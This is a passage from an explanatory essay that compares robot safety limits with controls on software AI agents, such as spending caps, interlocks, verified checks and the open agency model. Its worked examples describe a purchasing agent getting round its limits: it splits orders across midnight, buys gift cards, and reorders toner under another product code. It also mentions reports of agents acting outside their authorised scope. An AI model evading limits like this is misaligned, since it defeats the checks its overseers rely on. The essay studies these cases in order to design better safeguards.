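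A stock check could limit the purchasing agent much as a light curtain limits a robot. If the payment service had access to the stock list, it could refuse more toner whenever the firm already held eight months' supply. Preventing excess orders therefore depends partly on giving the service this measurement, and not only on the agent's judgement.

### A number derived from harm

The contact limits for robots draw on tests of when pressure begins to hurt, although the evidence for them is uneven. A firm can derive an agent's spending cap more directly. If it can afford to lose 10,000 euros and reviews purchases every five days, the daily cap should be at most 2,000 euros. Less frequent reviews require a lower cap, just as a slower sensor requires a larger separation distance.

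This calculation covers only the loss between one review and the next. An agent that orders 400 euros of toner every working day spends 100,000 euros in a year without reaching any of the limits, and a reviewer may miss the problem because each order looks normal. The force limits for robots have a similar weakness when contact is repeated. A yearly budget for each type of product would stop the toner orders, but the firm would have to choose and update more settings.

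The spending cap should also apply to the account the money comes from, rather than to each copy of the agent. If the firm starts ten copies and gives each its own cap of 2,000 euros a day, together they can spend 20,000 euros a day.

A numerical limit is much harder to derive for leaked data. One sentence about an unannounced product could do more damage than a thousand pages of old price lists, so a limit on how much text the agent may send out would correspond only weakly to harm.

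### A separate part that enforces the limit

Separate enforcement is the feature that carries over best, and several groups that use language models to run physical equipment have already adopted it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the model no authority to carry out actions. A validator checks every action the model proposes, and a conventionally engineered fallback takes over if the validator rejects one.

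*OperAItor* (2026) describes agents that run a simulated chemical plant under eleven interlocks, which override the agents' commands when a quantity such as reactor pressure reaches a threshold. The agents cannot change the thresholds or bypass the interlocks. The interlocks use the simulated plant's true state, even when the ordinary control system receives noisy or biased measurements. The purchasing firm's payment service should likewise check the amount it is about to transfer rather than the amount the model reports.

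Anyone who copies this arrangement still has to determine the numerical limits. *OperAItor* sets the plant's protective responses for its benchmark, without a formal study of the plant's hazards, and cautions against using the thresholds in a real plant.

The enforcing part also has to cover every way the agent can act on the outside world. A safety controller can stop a whole arm by cutting its power, but a software agent may have several ways to spend money. If its browser holds a saved company card, it can buy things without going through the payment service, and the caps will not apply.

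*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes the same problem for laboratory instruments. It recommends treating an agent as a fallible operator and refusing any request outside the permitted operating range before it reaches the hardware. It also proposes a shared lock so that two programs cannot change an instrument's settings at once. But a program that connects directly to the control system can bypass this lock unless a deeper layer also enforces it.

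Software agents are also starting to operate robot arms. In 2026 Anthropic released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets agents control laboratory and factory equipment. Each device's driver software produces a file listing what the agent can measure and adjust, and which safety limits will apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limits on an arm's speed and angles. Universal Robots plans to support the specification.

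An agent with this file should reach the limits less often, which would put less demand on the arm's safety functions. But Anthropic's announcement gives no performance level for the limits, so a factory would still have to rely on the robot's own safety controller.

### A known safe state

A robot arm that exceeds a limit usually stops, and a stopped arm is usually safe. The payment service can stop the purchasing agent just as easily by refusing to pay, but whether that is safe depends on how much of the task the agent has already done.

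Suppose the firm needs parts for a new cooling system. The agent orders a controller for 490 euros, a motor for 480, a pump for 450 and a tank for 400, which comes to 1,820 euros. The hoses cost another 240, which would bring the total to 2,060, so the payment service refuses that order. All the limits have worked as intended, but the firm now has 1,820 euros' worth of parts it cannot use without the hoses. Returning them at a 15% restocking charge would cost 273 euros. If the agent has already cancelled the maintenance contract for the old cooling system, the consequences could be much worse.

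The firm can avoid this by checking the whole basket before the agent places the first order. At 2,060 euros, the basket would go to a person for approval before the firm had spent anything. A stricter rule would allow an order only while the firm could still cancel every earlier order in the same basket. This rule resembles Thumm and Althoff's shield for robot arms, which always keeps a safe stop available.

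Stopping is especially awkward when a rule requires an action. In the calendar example, Doshi and colleagues require the agent to email every participant immediately after it changes a meeting. If another limit stops the agent between the change and the emails, the meeting will have moved but the agent won't have told the participants.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe either, and calls for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For the purchasing agent, this could be a short program that lists unfinished purchases and sends them to a member of staff.

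*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) lists a related problem, changing a limit during a task, among the open questions for language-model agents. A robot that receives a stricter speed limit can slow down in a fraction of a second. But if a manager cuts an agent's daily cap to 1,000 euros when it has already spent 1,400, the payment service can only refuse further orders.

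### Settings validated for each application

The firm can test its caps just as an integrator tests a safety plane. It can submit orders for 500 and 501 euros, an order that would bring the day's total to 2,001 euros, and an order to an unlisted supplier. It could run thousands of such tests in the time an integrator needs for one set of contact measurements.

Finding out whether the caps suit the job takes more thought. Doshi and colleagues adapt a method from aviation and other high-risk fields called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for harm caused by interactions between parts as well as by broken parts. Applied to the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

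1. List the people the agent affects, such as workshop staff and suppliers.
2. Write down what they value, and turn each value into a possible loss. Workshop staff value having parts on time, so one loss is an idle machine.
3. Identify what the agent could do to cause the loss, such as ordering only part of a basket.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
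5. Turn the requirements into rules that code can enforce, such as a check on the whole basket.

For the calendar agent, the researchers wrote the rules as a formal model and used software to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the software quickly found ways for private data to leak, but it found none with the rules in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The test covered only the model, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement software for a working agent.

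The analysis can take a lot of preparation. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* says that the main work of deployment is collecting each plant's diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits in a form the model can use. PERA's *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* says that engineers also need to understand how failures and attacks interact, because both can lead to the same accident.

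The validation can also go out of date without anyone at the firm making a change. In the steel bracket example earlier, somebody in the factory at least knew that the workpiece had changed. With the purchasing agent, the developer might update the model, or a listed supplier might begin to sell gift cards. The agent could then buy a 500-euro gift card within every limit and spend it at a shop that is not on the list, and all the tests of the caps would still pass.

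### Random faults and an agent that searches

The hardest difference between robots and software agents is in how their limits fail. PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, describes random faults, such as a component wearing out. A worn relay in the safety controller is no more likely to fail when the task program commands too high a speed, so engineers can estimate how often a fault and a dangerous command will coincide.

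When an agent's action is refused, it can keep trying others until it finds a way to complete its task. Suppose staff ask for 3,000 euros' worth of parts by the morning, and the payment service resets the daily total at midnight. If the agent orders 2,000 euros' worth just before midnight and the rest just after, it has obeyed the cap as written. A conventional purchasing program would be unlikely to do this by accident. The firm can close the gap by counting the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

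Suppose one in 10,000 ways of placing an order gets round a limit. A faulty program that picked one way at random each day would take about 27 years on average to find it. An agent that tried 1,000 different ways a day would find it within ten days, and an agent that could work out the gap from the wording of the rule might need only one attempt. Once an agent had found the gap, it could use it for every order. The 1 in 10,000 figure measures the size of the gap and is a poor guide to how often the limit will fail.

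The payment service's hardware could still have a PFH, but it would leave out the failures that matter most here. A second check may not help much, because two checks based on the same written rules probably share some gaps, like two channels with a common weakness. An agent's search will tend to end at one of those shared gaps.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) both reported that agents had acted outside their authorised scope. In Anthropic's case, the limits had been misconfigured.

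Machine safety has some experience with failures that are not random. A gap in a rule is a systematic failure, and ISO 13849-1 gives no rate for those either. Designers also try to remove workers' reasons for defeating a safeguard. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be to explain each refusal and give the agent an easy way to ask a person for a larger budget. The agent might then try to find another route less often, but this would not guarantee that it never tried.

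### The case for simple checks with guarantees

If nobody can estimate how often an agent will find a gap, one answer is to prove that no gap exists. Dalrymple and colleagues call their three-part version of this approach guaranteed safe AI.

| Part | Its role | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's actions affect the world | Each payment adds to the day's total |
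| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The total never exceeds 2,000 euros |
| Verifier | Proves that the specification holds in the world model, or puts a limit on the chance that it does not | A proof about the payment service's code |

The proof that the daily cap holds is short. The total starts each day at zero. The payment service pays an order only if the total plus that order is at most 2,000 euros, so the total is still at most 2,000 euros after every order. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so it holds however cleverly or persistently the agent searches for a way around the cap.

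Writing the proof can also expose mistakes. The proof holds only if the payment service handles one order at a time. Suppose the day's total is 1,600 euros, and the service checks two 400-euro orders at the same moment. Each would appear to bring the total to 2,000, so both would pass and the total would reach 2,400. A tester who submitted orders one by one would miss this error.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give this kind of assurance, because testers can miss a serious failure that an attacker may be better at finding. They compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They also name simple uses that would be valuable now, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A spending cap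 is similarly modest. Because the assumptions are written down, regulators and the public can challenge them.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the common objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, stated or not. In a simple case they give, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proven property holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per order, the guaranteed probability for 1,000 orders is only about 37%. The problem is worse for an agent that searches, because its search may find the cases in which the model is wrong.

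They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans in the world, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because the knowledge that makes an agent good at planning may be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can inspect or use in a proof.

Eric Drexler, of the University of Oxford, proposed a different arrangement in 2023, which he calls the open agency model. Instead of one agent that plans and acts, separate systems propose plans, criticise them and carry out limited tasks with set budgets and deadlines. He mentions travel planning as an everyday example, in which the limited task is making the reservations. The purchasing job could be divided in the same way:

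1. One or more models propose ways to restock the workshop. None of them can spend money.
2. Other models compare the proposals and look for mistakes.
3. A person chooses one, which fixes the items, suppliers and prices.
4. A purchasing program places exactly those orders, within the caps.

This addresses the problem of search more directly than a tighter cap would, because the models that search for solutions cannot make payments and the program that makes them does no searching. The models need not be weak, since Drexler divides the roles without specifying how capable each system is.

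The arrangement is weaker if the proposing and criticising models make the same mistakes, or if the person approves plans without reading them. It would also be slow for a 40-euro order. Drexler accepts that a single agent can be efficient and unproblematic for a narrow task, and thinks his model best suits large projects such as building a factory.

In 2024, Dalrymple added a note to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he wrote as davidad, saying that he still considered his later programme, Safeguarded AI, an open agency architecture.

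### The case that most harm lies in meaning and context

A 300-euro gift basket from a listed supplier is a kind gesture if it goes to a retiring colleague, but it may be a bribe if it goes to the official deciding on the firm's building permit. Because the price, supplier and product are the same, any cap on them would allow both orders or block both. Judging the order requires knowing who the recipient is and what the firm wants from them.

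Much of an office agent's work is like this, because it consists of telling people things and making commitments on the firm's behalf. On this view, a spending cap prevents a kind of harm that banks and accountants already know how to limit, but does not prevent the new kinds. The cap could even make things worse if managers see it working and stop reading what the agent sends out.

OpenAI writes that an agent's steps can each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. Anthropic concludes that whether an action is acceptable or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. If so, safety depends largely on giving the model the right information and training it to use that information well.

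OpenAI has also added a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action and can pause the agent and alert the user. OpenAI tested its new safeguards itself by replaying a small set of earlier cases. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

Any system that judges context can misjudge it. Doshi and colleagues accept that most of the risk comes from combinations of tools, data and circumstances, but they still want fixed rules at the points where the agent acts. They argue that safeguards based on a second model make failures rarer but don't rule them out, and that a persistent attacker may need only one success.

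Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and hard to define formally, and that a simple substitute for it can fail once a system optimises against it. Suppose the firm blocks toner orders whenever it has eight months' supply. An agent that keeps trying to place the order might choose the same toner under a different product code, which the stock check would treat as a new item.

The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on how far a firm will narrow the agent's job. If the payment service accepts only orders for delivery to the firm's own address, the agent can't send a gift basket to the official, but it also can't send one to the retired colleague's home. If the order form has no free-text field, the agent can't mention the unannounced product in a delivery note. For this reason, Doshi and colleagues recommend agents built for one task, and add that some high-stakes work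 may be unsuitable for agents altogether.

Each of these restrictions replaces a judgement about meaning with a check that a simple program can do. They suit an agent that restocks a workshop, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers cannot do its job without writing free text and deciding what to disclose.
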